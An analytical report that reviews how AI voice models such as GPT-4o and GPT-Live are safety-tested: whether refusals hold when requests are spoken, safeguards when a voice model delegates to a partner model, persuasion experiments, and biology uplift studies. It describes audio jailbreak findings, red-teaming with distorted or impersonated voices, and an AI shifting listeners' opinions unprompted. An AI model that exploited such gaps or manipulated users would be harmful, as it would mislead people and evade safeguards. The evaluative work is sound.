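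These are good reasons to expect text tests to find at least as much as spoken ones, but OpenAI published little direct evidence of this for GPT-4o. It ran four general tests of knowledge and common sense in speech, including questions on virology, college biology and computer security, and compared the results for different speakers. GPT-4o did marginally but not significantly worse with 27 varied English voices than with OpenAI's own preset voices, which is useful evidence that accent makes little difference to how well the model answers. OpenAI did not report text scores alongside the spoken ones, so readers can't tell how much better or worse the model did when the questions were spoken instead of typed.

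The 22 medical tests were also run only in text. GPT-4o improved on its predecessor in 21 of them, but OpenAI wrote that future work would have to establish whether results on such knowledge tests transfer from text to voice, as it had seen with refusals.

A typed test also has to run on the right network. GPT-4o handles text and speech with the same weights, so testers who typed to it were testing the network that would later talk. Halden could make a similar claim if it typed its biology questions to Tern Voice, but its spring result came from Tern, before the speech training. The separation is greater in GPT-Live, where the voice model and GPT-5.5 are different networks. A typed test of GPT-5.5 provides evidence about the model that does the delegated work, but little about the one that listens and speaks.

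### The judgement that GPT-Live could not plausibly be High

The Safety Advisory Group's judgement about GPT-Live-1 and its smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini, therefore needs a different argument, which is that the voice models are too weak to matter without delegation. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI relies on the voice models being less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5.5 that reasons at length before it answers. This inference works if GPT-5.5 Thinking is below High in self-improvement and if general intelligence scores are a fair guide to skill in AI research. Both assumptions are reasonable, and a voice model that can't run code is unlikely to automate research. OpenAI could have made the reasoning easier to check by naming the evaluations and giving the scores.

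The same comparison would not work for biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* says the company treats that model, the faster version, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. If one model is above a threshold, a weaker model could be on either side of it. OpenAI does not use the comparison for biology, but it offers no other evidence about what the voice models know. The biology section of the GPT-Live card describes safeguards: the protections of the underlying models, monitors that can end a call, and action against users who repeatedly abuse the system. On cybersecurity, the card does address capability, saying that the voice models lack broad access to tools of their own and cannot execute code.

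Some indirect evidence comes from GPQA, a set of expert-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 did substantially better on it than Advanced Voice Mode, the ChatGPT voice system it replaced as the default. But every version of GPT-Live in the published comparisons had a GPT-5.5 model in the background, so much of the improvement may come from that model. A score for GPT-Live-1 alone would be more direct evidence about the advisory group's judgement, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't include one.

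In ChatGPT Voice, however, the voice model can delegate to GPT-5.5. OpenAI ran its refusal tests with delegation switched on, to match the product, while the advisory group judged capability without it. The card has no capability result for the two models together. The pair seems unlikely to answer written questions better than GPT-5.5 alone, but this is less clear for tasks in which the user benefits from talking while working, such as a laboratory procedure.

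### Refusals and filters in speech

The GPT-4o system card provides the best published evidence on whether refusals carry over from text to voice, because OpenAI compared the same kind of test in both. OpenAI converted its existing written safety prompts to audio with a text-to-speech system, such as its own Voice Engine. It played the audio to GPT-4o, transcribed the spoken reply and ran the transcript through the classifier it already used for written answers. This let OpenAI reuse years of test material without recording anyone.

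| Measure | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that were not unsafe | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Share of responses that were not needless refusals | 0.81 | 0.82 |

OpenAI's description of this as strong transfer is fair. The model had learned most of its refusals from text, and they mostly held when the request and the answer were spoken. But the fall from 0.95 to 0.93 means that unsafe responses rose from 5 in 100 to 7 in 100, an increase of 40%. OpenAI gives no margin of error for these figures, so the difference may be noise. In a category where one bad answer could do great damage, a developer would want to know whether the increase is real.

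OpenAI describes the method's limits. The text-to-speech system can garble a prompt, so a strange reply may be caused by the test rather than the model. Synthetic voices may differ from those of real users, who vary in tone, talk over each other and call from noisy places. A transcript of the reply leaves out anything that isn't a word, such as a sound effect or a change of voice. OpenAI used separate classifiers to look for some of these problems.

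The clean synthetic recordings left out conditions in which the model seemed to do worse. During testing, OpenAI saw "anecdotal evidence" that safety behaviour weakened when the audio was poor or contained background noise or echoes. It saw similar decreases when someone interrupted the model, intentionally or not. OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large the effect was. The scores of 0.93 and 0.82 are therefore best read as results for clear, uninterrupted speech without background noise.

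Other studies have found much weaker transfer in other models. *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (Yang et al., 2025) found that several openly available audio models gave harmful answers to about 69 per cent of harmful spoken questions on average. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee et al., 2025) found that training text models further to process images weakened their safety behaviour, even when the training data was harmless. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, since the models and safety training were different, but they are a reason not to assume that refusals transfer by default. They are directly relevant to cases like Tern Voice, where a developer adds a modality to a finished text model.

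OpenAI had better test material for GPT-Live than it had for GPT-4o two years earlier. It built one set of tests from recordings of conversations that users had agreed to share, and another from synthetic speech it created to cover difficult cases. Higher scores in the table are better.

| Category | Advanced Voice Mode, real users | GPT-Live-1, real users | Advanced Voice Mode, synthetic | GPT-Live-1, synthetic |
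|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The gains on illicit behaviour are large in both sets. Part of the improvement on real speech may come from how OpenAI chose the prompts, since it built that set around cases where the older models were not yet giving ideal responses. A new model would tend to beat the old one on such a set even if the two were equally safe overall, because the set over-represents the old model's failures but not the new model's.

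In the emotional reliance tests, GPT-Live-1 did much better than its predecessor on synthetic speech but slightly worse on real users' speech, though the decline may be due to chance. OpenAI still concludes that, in general, strong results on synthetic prompts "may not translate to production behavior", a caution that also applies to its 2024 method. Real conversations are longer and more ambiguous, and some users repeatedly press the model.

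It is also unclear how much of the sound reached the model in the test with real users. OpenAI writes that it transcribed the recordings, then generated the model's response and evaluated it. This could mean that the model received the transcripts, which would have left out the users' tone and background noise. For the synthetic set, OpenAI says explicitly that the input was speech. OpenAI's red teamers did test distorted audio, childlike voices and impersonation, with the outer filters switched off. The company reports that its fixes still worked in later rounds, but gives no scores.

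All of these figures compare one voice system with another. OpenAI did not publish scores for GPT-5.5 answering the same requests in text, so the card shows that GPT-Live-1 is mostly safer than its predecessor but not whether it is as safe as the text model. GPT-4o's two scores from 2024 remain more direct evidence of whether text results carry over to voice, though OpenAI has since replaced that model for most voice conversations.

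Refusals can also change between one voice model and the next. OpenAI began to release GPT-Live-1.1 in ChatGPT on 15 October 2026, according to Exame's *ChatGPT ganha voz de 'vovó' e promete entender melhor diferentes sotaques* (2026), and OpenAI's index lists a system card for it. kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, a Russian-language news report, says that the new models broadly match their predecessors but did worse on sensitive content, mental health, emotional reliance and violence. OpenAI plans to investigate the causes. The tests left out the public product's additional protections, so users may notice less of a difference. But if safety scores can drop in an update that mainly improved speech and pronunciation, a developer has little reason to assume that they will stay the same in the larger change from text to voice.

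### Safeguards after a hand-over

With delegation, the developer can leave the most difficult requests to a model whose safeguards it has already tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* (2026) describes that model's safeguards as the company's strongest to date. When GPT-Live-1 sends it a question about chemistry, GPT-5.5 applies the same safety training as it would to a typed question. This is an advantage over a native model that answers everything alone, and it matters more as people move to voice. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reported that OpenAI sees the release as a step towards a future in which people mainly talk to AI.

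The safeguards can only act on what the voice model and its software pass on. A worrying remark from ten minutes earlier might be missing, and the voice model may have answered some of the questions itself. OpenAI's monitors on the live conversation could catch what the stronger model misses, so they are an important part of the case for safety. OpenAI hasn't published a test of how often GPT-5.5 refuses a delegated request compared with the same request in writing. Such a test would be fairly simple to run and would address the premise more directly than any score in the GPT-Live card.

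The stronger model can also change. When OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers on 10 September 2026, it named GPT-6 Astra as the partner, a model it had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity earlier that month. Astra has its own safeguards, so the premise still holds, but all of the protection on delegated work now depends on how good those safeguards are and how well they work on requests that arrive through another model.

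The premise is much less reassuring when the partner model comes from another company. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026) says that developers can delegate to "a third-party model" as well as to OpenAI's own. Delegated work then has the safeguards of whichever model the developer picked, which may be strong, weak or absent. 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026) reports the same choice for GPT-Live-1.1, which OpenAI opened to developers on 20 November. OpenAI wrote its July card for a product in which its own models did the delegated work, so the card's reasoning about inherited safeguards doesn't extend to third-party models.

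There is a good argument that this adds little danger when the harm comes from written information, because a developer who wants answers from an unguarded model can already type to it, and GPT-Live-1 only supplies the conversation around it. The argument is weaker for harms done through the conversation itself, such as a fraudulent phone call, and OpenAI advertises telephone support as one of the model's strengths.

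In the GPT-Live card, OpenAI promised to reassess cybersecurity safeguards before giving the voice models additional tools. The release to developers now lets them connect GPT-Live-1 to a partner that makes tool calls. OpenAI's sample code links it to Codex, the company's coding agent, with permission to read files but not change them. The promise could be read to cover this, but OpenAI could say that the voice model itself has no new tools because the partner uses them. The September announcement has no section on safety and mentions no reassessment.

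For GPT-Live-1.1, kv.by reports that neither version showed a significant threat in biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. This wording could equally describe the results of new capability tests or another judgement that the voice models are too weak to need them.

GPT-Live does not yet support live video or screen sharing. The-geek.ru's *OpenAI сделает GPT-Live основным голосовым режимом ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI will switch off its older voice modes on 11 December 2026, but will keep Advanced Voice Mode for these two features until GPT-Live supports them. It gives no date for that support. Once it is added, GPT-Live will be able to watch what a user is doing and ask a stronger model about it, but the judgement OpenAI published in July covered a system that could only listen to live events.

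## Persuasion by voice, image and video

A speaker's delivery can make a claim more convincing, but OpenAI rated GPT-4o lower for persuasion in speech than in text. Those ratings are weak evidence about the effect of the voice itself, because the two studies behind them differed in many other ways.

### Persuasion, deception and dependence

As a risk category, persuasion means a model's ability to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. Every good explanation does this to some extent, so developers worry about persuasion on an unusual scale or with unusually serious consequences, such as a model shifting an election or talking an official into a disastrous decision.

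Suppose a town is about to vote on selling its waterworks, and a campaign uses a voice model to phone residents. If the model gives one resident accurate information about how the sale would affect her water bill and she changes her mind, it has persuaded her. If it changes her mind by falsely claiming that the mayor owns shares in the buyer, it has also deceived her. If she comes to rely on its daily calls for company, she has become emotionally dependent on it, even if she and the model never discuss the vote again. OpenAI's GPT-4o system card discusses emotional reliance as one of the model's effects on society, separately from persuasion.

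Experimenters usually measure persuasion by asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation, which measures the combined effect of true and false claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, checked the accuracy of the claims separately. They found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasive effect, so a high persuasion score does not show whether the model was honest. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05).

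Pictures and video fit this kind of experiment less well. A generated clip of the mayor accepting an envelope changes Ruth's mind by giving her false evidence, not by making an argument about the waterworks, so a test in which the model openly argues a case would miss most of the danger.

### Why a voice might persuade more, or less

A voice can convey warmth and emphasis that print lacks. In a spoken conversation, Ruth also has to answer within seconds and can't easily look something up or reread a sentence that seemed wrong. A human-sounding voice may lead her to treat the model as a person even though she knows it isn't one. OpenAI warned in the GPT-4o card that a lifelike voice could worsen users' misplaced trust in a model's false statements.

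The main counterargument is that speech delivers facts slowly. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people typed to an AI system or to a human persuader. Elite competitive debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI systems averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed, its effect on opinion fell by 4.2 percentage points, to the level of debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all groups of persuaders, human and AI, this number closely predicted how far opinions moved.

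Speech would limit a model in the same way, though less severely. At 150 words a minute, a voice needs about two minutes to speak 294 words, and most listeners would interrupt it. The median conversation in these experiments lasted 14 minutes, so a voice model that talked for half of that time would speak about 1,050 words. The unrestricted text models wrote about 1,900 words per conversation and the slowed ones about 350. If persuasiveness depended only on the amount of information, a voice model would fall between the two.

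The slowed AI is also some evidence against the idea that seeming human is what persuades people. Participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like than the fast version on a 100-point scale, yet it changed their opinions less. Any benefit from seeming human was smaller than the loss from saying less. That result comes from text, and the balance could differ on the telephone, where people can also respond to a voice.

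Evidence on warmth is mixed too. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism and coded the transcripts for sycophancy, defined as flattering the user or avoiding real disagreement. Participants who met with sycophancy felt better about the conversation and found the model more persuasive, but their opinions moved no further than other participants' did. The researchers did not assign sycophancy at random, so this is only an association. Still, it suggests that listeners' ratings of how convincing a voice was are a poor substitute for measuring whether their opinions changed.

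An artificial voice or face could also put people off. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) reports that viewers gave a video's message an average credibility score of 6.18 in its original form and 5.64 when both picture and narration were synthetic. But credibility is a different measure from opinion change, and people don't necessarily resist an argument because a machine made it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that written policy messages shifted readers' opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and that telling readers an AI was the author made no significant difference. Synthetic voices and faces are also becoming more realistic, so any protection their noticeable flaws provide is likely to shrink.

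### OpenAI's two studies of GPT-4o

OpenAI's experiments are unusual because a developer ran them on its own model in both modalities and published the results in one place.

| | Text study | Voice study |
|---|---|---|
| Material from GPT-4o | Articles and chatbot conversations | Audio clips and spoken conversations |
| Human comparison | Articles by professional writers | A clip made by a person, or a conversation with one |
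| Opinion measured | Views on selected political topics | Hypothetical party preference |
| Follow-up | None reported | After one week |
| Result | Not more persuasive overall, but ahead in 3 of 12 comparisons | 78 per cent of the human effect for clips, 65 per cent for conversations |
| Rating | Medium, by a small margin | Low |

The text rating also determined GPT-4o's overall rating of Medium, because the framework of the time used a model's highest rating in any category.

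OpenAI does not explain what counted as exceeding the human material, so it is hard to judge how much the AI's lead in three of twelve comparisons means. If AI and human writing were equally persuasive, the AI would come out slightly ahead in about six of the twelve by luck. Three narrow leads would therefore suggest that the AI's writing was usually less persuasive, while three leads too large to be luck would be more worrying.

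For the voice study, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where three forecasting groups considered the Senate race safe, presumably to avoid influencing a close one. Some participants heard a recording and others had a conversation. In each case, the speaker was either GPT-4o or a human.

Each of OpenAI's percentages compares GPT-4o with a different human baseline, so clips could have the higher percentage but the smaller effect. For example, if a conversation with a person moved listeners 4 points towards a party on a scale of 0 to 100, a conversation with GPT-4o, at 65 per cent of that effect, would move them 2.6 points. If a recording by a person moved listeners only 2 points, GPT-4o's recording, at 78 per cent, would move them 1.56 points. OpenAI did not publish the baselines, so outsiders can't convert its percentages into points or tell whether GPT-4o was more persuasive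 in clips or in conversation.

A speaker that is less persuasive per conversation can also have a larger total effect by reaching more people. Fifty volunteers who make 20 calls each reach 1,000 people, and at 4 points per call they shift opinion by a total of 4,000 points. A voice model that calls 10,000 people and moves each of them 2.6 points shifts opinion by 26,000. OpenAI compared the model's effect per conversation with a human speaker's, which doesn't account for how many conversations a campaign could afford.

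OpenAI surveyed opinions again one week later and found an effect of 0.8 per cent for AI conversations and -0.72 per cent for AI clips, meaning that people who had heard a clip had moved slightly in the opposite direction. OpenAI gives no margins of error or corresponding human figures, and it is unclear whether the numbers are points on a scale or percentages of something else. Probably almost none of the effect remained. This is reassuring about lasting changes in opinion, but less so about short-term effects, such as those of a call on the evening before a vote.

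OpenAI based both ratings on "pre-registered thresholds", which it set before it saw the results. This is good practice because it stops a company from changing the thresholds afterwards. But the system card does not give their values, and OpenAI does not appear to have published them elsewhere. Its 2023 framework described the levels of persuasion only in general terms, by comparison with material that people produce. Readers therefore know that GPT-4o's voice was below the threshold for Medium, but not how far below.

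### Whether Low for voice and Medium for text are comparable

On the system card's web page, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o's voice "doesn't meaningfully increase Preparedness risks". For persuasion, that conclusion would require evidence that the model is no more persuasive aloud than in writing. The two studies can't provide this evidence because the first measured people's views on a single policy and the second measured which party they preferred. Policy views are probably easier to change than party preference, so the same model could seem less persuasive in the second study even if its voice made it more persuasive.

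Other research confirms that results depend on the outcome measured. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation style. The results for attitudes did not predict the results for behaviour, such as signing a petition. The combinations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that led the most people to act.

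OpenAI also changed the human comparison. The text study compared GPT-4o chatbots with human-written articles, while the voice study compared GPT-4o conversations with live human ones. Conversation is an advantage in itself. According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a typed conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent.

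If human speakers gain about as much from conversation as AI text does, a live conversation with a person has about 1.5 times the effect of a recording by a person. GPT-4o's spoken conversation had 65 per cent of the effect of a live human conversation, so it would have about 0.98 times the effect of the recording. The voice would therefore have been about as persuasive as a human being if it had been compared with the kind of fixed material that OpenAI used in the text study. This calculation is only an illustration, because it applies a figure for AI text to human speech, but it shows that the harder comparison with live conversation could alone explain much of the difference between Medium and Low.

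The follow-up results are equally hard to compare. The same *Levers* study found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a typed conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later, whereas the effect OpenAI measured for voice was close to zero after a week. The effect of spoken arguments may fade faster, perhaps because people hear fewer facts and can't reread them. Or party preference may return to normal sooner than a view on a policy most people had hardly considered.

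The Low rating is decent evidence that GPT-4o, speaking aloud in 2024, was less politically persuasive than the people OpenAI compared it with. To find out whether speech makes the model more persuasive, OpenAI would have had to randomly assign people to type or talk to the same model about the same question.

### Later experiments in text, speech and video

The closest study to that experiment, *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), is about shopping rather than elections. Its 576 American participants chose between pairs of products, such as two shampoos at the same price, one of which had less packaging. Most of them then talked with an AI about sustainability for at least five minutes and chose again. Some typed to a plain chatbot, while others spoke to an animated character with a synthetic voice, which was a beluga whale, Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson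 or an unnamed woman. A control group had no conversation.

The fairest comparison is between the chatbot and the unnamed woman, because the researchers gave both a neutral personality and the same facts. People who spoke to the woman chose about 0.4 more low-packaging products out of four than people who typed to the chatbot, a statistically significant difference. The chatbot did no better than having no conversation. But the two groups' scores on a questionnaire about environmental attitudes did not differ significantly, and none of the five AI versions made people more willing than the control group to donate or to share climate information.

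This is a real but narrow advantage for a talking character over text, and no participant bought anything. The woman differed from the chatbot in having a face, a voice and a spoken conversation, and the design can't show which of these mattered. About two months later, after some participants had held another session, only the whale still had a clear advantage over the control group. The chatbot was also a weak example of text persuasion, since the researchers had told it to hold an everyday conversation rather than make the dense arguments that work best in typed political persuasion.

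An earlier comparison, *Future You* (2025), tested text, voice and avatar versions of an AI that plays the user's older self to strengthen the user's sense of connection to their future. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn describe its main effects as similar across the three versions. They also mention a virtual reality study in which a visible character made people feel more strongly that someone was there but did not reliably lead them to choose healthier snacks.

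Other studies show that spoken AI can persuade, but not whether it persuades better than text. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 argued with 32 people in text and 24 in audio about questions such as whether social media make people stupid. Both groups changed their beliefs more than people who had discussed an unrelated topic. The groups were too small for a precise comparison, and the audio group could also read a transcript while they listened.

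The study of feminism by Frantzi and colleagues was much larger, with 616 participants, and used only speech. People rated their view from 0 (feminism has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far), talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, and then rated it again. A control group recorded their own opinions without hearing a reply.

| Position given to GPT-4o | Change compared with the control group |
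|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 points in that direction |
| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 points in that direction |
| None | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" |

The researchers told the model which position to hold but never told it to persuade anyone, and it moved opinions even when it had no assigned position. Developers who test persuasion only by ordering a model to win an argument could miss this. The experiment had no text group. Because the system was a pipeline, in which the voice added no knowledge or strategy to what the text model supplied, including such a group would have isolated the effect of speech almost perfectly.

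The strongest results for AI persuasion come from text. Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems changed political opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In conversations to raise money for Save the Children, participants who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while those who talked to canvassers from a fundraising firm gave 6.6 pence more. An earlier version of the paper was titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, and the later title adds that this happened in text-based dialogue. That limit matters because canvassers normally work face to face or by telephone and may lose some of their skill when they have to type.

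Speech may favour people, but comparing this result with OpenAI's finding that GPT-4o's voice was less persuasive than a human speaker does not establish that. The newer study included several models released well after GPT-4o's voice, and its opinions and human opponents were different. Models also differ in persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. The persuasiveness of a voice system that delegates to another model could therefore depend on which model supplies the arguments.

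The best evidence on video concerns material made by people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wittenberg and others that found political video only slightly more persuasive than text. They also cite an experiment on video conversations in which attentive, non-judgemental listening did not make the persuader more effective. Both results are evidence against large persuasive gains from a face or a sympathetic manner. Neither study tested fabricated recordings of real events or generated still images, so the most distinctive risk of image and video models remains almost unmeasured.

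### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Since April 2025, OpenAI has relied on measures such as investigating covert influence operations and restricting political campaigning and lobbying, rather than on tracking persuasion.

Two of the criteria for tracked categories look like the biggest obstacles to listing persuasion. The harm must be severe, and it would be very hard to trace harm on the scale the framework requires to changed opinions. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to repair, whereas opinions usually change gradually and other people can argue back. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues supports OpenAI on this second point, because five to ten months after a typed conversation the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9.

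But even a temporary effect can decide an election. If a model shifts enough votes, the result stands for years, even if every voter changes back within a month. Persuasion also meets some of the other criteria better now than in 2025. Experiments with thousands of participants have shown that researchers can measure it, and a system that beats world-class debaters in written debates gives a campaign a level of skill it could not have hired before.

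Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had founded an organisation to detect political deepfakes, told Fortune at the time that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology and democracy, argued that it ignored context, since children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states may be much more vulnerable than the average user. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence.

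Usage rules and investigations also have practical limits, because they apply after a model is in use and address people who break the rules. They don't show how persuasive a new model is, and they would not catch the unprompted drift in opinion that Frantzi and colleagues measured, which involved no misuse. The 2023 framework would have required OpenAI to rate GPT-Live for persuasion, but under the current one, the Safety Advisory Group's judgement about the voice models did not have to cover it.

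### Google DeepMind's manipulation level and the European Code

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind instead added a level for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches the level if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations while interacting with them, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Including behaviour is sensible because opinions predict it poorly. The definition doesn't name a modality, so it covers all of them.

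In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers described a way to test models for manipulation, in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered questions about public policy, finance or health, and either chatted with a model or read information on static cards. The researchers measured how far the model changed beliefs and behaviour (its efficacy) and how often it used manipulative tactics (its propensity). A model that used these tactics more often was not consistently more successful, so counting them in transcripts can't substitute for experiments with human participants.

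This method separates manipulation from ordinary persuasion better than OpenAI's studies of GPT-4o did. But like OpenAI's text study, it compares an interactive model with material that can't respond. This weakness makes it more likely to flag a risk, which is a safer error than missing one. The conversations were also typed, so a developer who relied on them to assess a model that speaks would again be assuming that the result applies to speech.

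Unlike OpenAI's framework, the European Code of Practice includes harmful manipulation. It is one of four risks that every signatory to the Code's safety chapter must assess, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, and cyber offence. The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It specifically mentions multi-turn conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

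A phone call from a voice model could closely match that description. As a signatory, OpenAI would therefore have to consider whether adding speech to a model covered by the AI Act undermines its earlier reasons for accepting the risk of manipulation. It could run a new experiment or argue in writing that the text results still apply.

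## Biological risk when a model can see and talk in the laboratory

A model can persuade or deceive people through conversation alone, but making a biological weapon also requires practical work in a laboratory. A model can help with that work only by taking in information about it and giving information to the person doing it. Pictures, video and speech let the model do more of both, so a text-only biology test might understate the risk from a model that can see and talk.

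### Why practical skill limits novices

Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but can't fully put into words. A recipe can tell a beginner to knead dough until it is elastic, but an experienced baker knows how elastic dough feels and when it needs more water. Laboratory work depends on similar judgements. Scientists learn many of them by watching colleagues and failing, and their written instructions often leave out things they do without noticing.

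Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, write that people untrained in biology often lack skill more than knowledge. OpenAI (2024) made the same point about mass spectrometry, a method of identifying molecules by their mass. A novice can easily learn that an experiment requires it, and may even write out the steps, but will find it much harder to perform correctly on real samples. This distinction matters for OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns help to novices. If written information were enough, the internet would already have removed much of the barrier, and a model that only repeated it would add little.

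When an experiment fails, a novice with a text model has to notice the failure, describe it, get a correct diagnosis and carry out the remedy. A beginning baker whose loaf comes out dense may type only that her bread is bad, because she doesn't know which features of the loaf matter. If she can send a photograph, she no longer has to describe the loaf. With live video, she might not have to notice the problem, because the model could comment on the dough before it went into the oven. Speech lets her ask a question and hear the answer when her hands are too floury to type, and it would help someone wearing gloves at a laboratory bench in the same way.

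There are also reasons to expect only a small gain. A photograph shows how something looks now, but the mistake that caused the problem may have happened an hour ago, and many causes of failure are invisible. A beginner may point the camera at the wrong thing. She is also poorly equipped to recognise a confident wrong answer, which could waste more of her time than no answer at all. Even if the model correctly tells her to handle the dough more gently, the advice won't give her the skill to do it.

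### What GPT-4o's biology assessment measured

OpenAI's 2024 assessment of GPT-4o tested written answers to questions about creating biological threats. OpenAI wrote the questions and detailed marking schemes with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents. The questions covered the main stages of creating a threat, from the first idea to release. Experts and novices answered with help from the internet, from GPT-4o or from the research version that did not refuse, and OpenAI rated the model's biological risk Low. But the participants only answered questions, so the study could not show whether GPT-4o would have helped anyone carry the answers out.

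OpenAI also gave the model an automated set of questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, on which it scored 69 per cent. This was a consensus score, for which the model answers each question ten times and the tester marks its most common answer. Such a score can be higher than the share of correct answers a user would get by asking each question once. If the model is right in four attempts out of ten and divides the other six equally among three wrong answers, the consensus is correct, but a user who asks once has a 60 per cent chance of getting a wrong answer. OpenAI published no human score for this set, so readers can't tell whether 69 per cent is closer to a novice's score or an expert's. A written test can also cover only the tacit knowledge that somebody has managed to put into words.

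In a separate part of the same system card, OpenAI reports that expert scientists among its testers found GPT-4o could sometimes interpret contamination in bacterial growth and identify some protein families from an image of their structure. But the model was unreliable, often misreading scientific terms and genetic sequences and making frequent errors with complex multi-panel figures. These were testers' observations, without a success rate. The errors with complex figures are also less reassuring than they seem, since a novice with a failed experiment is more likely to photograph the result than to show the model a figure from a journal.

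OpenAI had already assessed image input in its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could process pictures. A footnote in the GPT-4o system card states that OpenAI also evaluated text and vision in the new model and found no additional risks beyond those in the GPT-4 and GPT-4V cards. This compares GPT-4o with the previous year's models, so it does not show how much image input adds to what a person can do with text alone.

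### What came of the Los Alamos plan

In July 2024, a month before it published the GPT-4o card, OpenAI announced a study that could have answered this question, to be run with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. According to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024), OpenAI's earlier research had found that GPT-4 gave a "mild uplift" in providing information relevant to biological threats. But the participants in that research did written tasks and used only text.

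The new study would put experts and novices at a laboratory bench with GPT-4o and its voice system, which OpenAI had not yet released. They would do harmless tasks that stood in for more dangerous ones. OpenAI thought voice and vision could speed up learning, because a user who didn't recognise all the equipment could show it to the model and use the camera to solve problems. OpenAI expected the study to be the first experiment with multimodal frontier models in a laboratory.

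The study that Romero-Severson and colleagues published in December 2025 was much smaller and used text. All ten subjects were Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience, and they spent three days trying to make common bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use the internet and type questions to o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The other five had only the internet.

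While designing the study, the researchers gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that handled text, voice and video, because they expected untrained people to respond better to spoken and visual instructions than to text. The volunteers generally found it distracting and went back to written instructions. Some said the model interrupted them with questions too often, some disliked its voice, and some had trouble getting the camera to show their workspace. The model also often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none, which the researchers called the "red-button" problem.

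These difficulties seemed to disappear when the researchers switched to o1, although users complained that its long answers slowed them down. The researchers changed the model and the interface at the same time, so the improvement doesn't show that text works better at the bench. They also describe their voice and video interface as less refined than those of public products. They think voice and vision will probably be essential to the kind of laboratory assistant that would help low-skilled people most.

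In the final study, three of the five people with o1 completed all three days at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with o1 and three without. Laboratory analysis confirmed the intended protein for three people with o1 and two without. These numbers are too small to establish an effect. If o1 had made no difference and the four first-time successes had been spread randomly among the ten participants, at least three would have fallen in the o1 group about a quarter of the time. Experts also gave hints to people who were stuck.

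Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore say only that their results are consistent with uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory's newsletter item *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) is less cautious and says the findings show ways AI can raise novices' skills in complex experiments. Neither publication measures what voice or vision contributed.

The researchers warn that even a change in the user interface could increase or reduce uplift, so a result for a typed interface may not hold for a spoken one when the model is the same. They also think that laboratory studies take too long to repeat for every release. They propose running a few large ones to find out exactly where a model helps, then using the findings to build cheaper tests that include text, video and sound.

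### The Virology Capabilities Test

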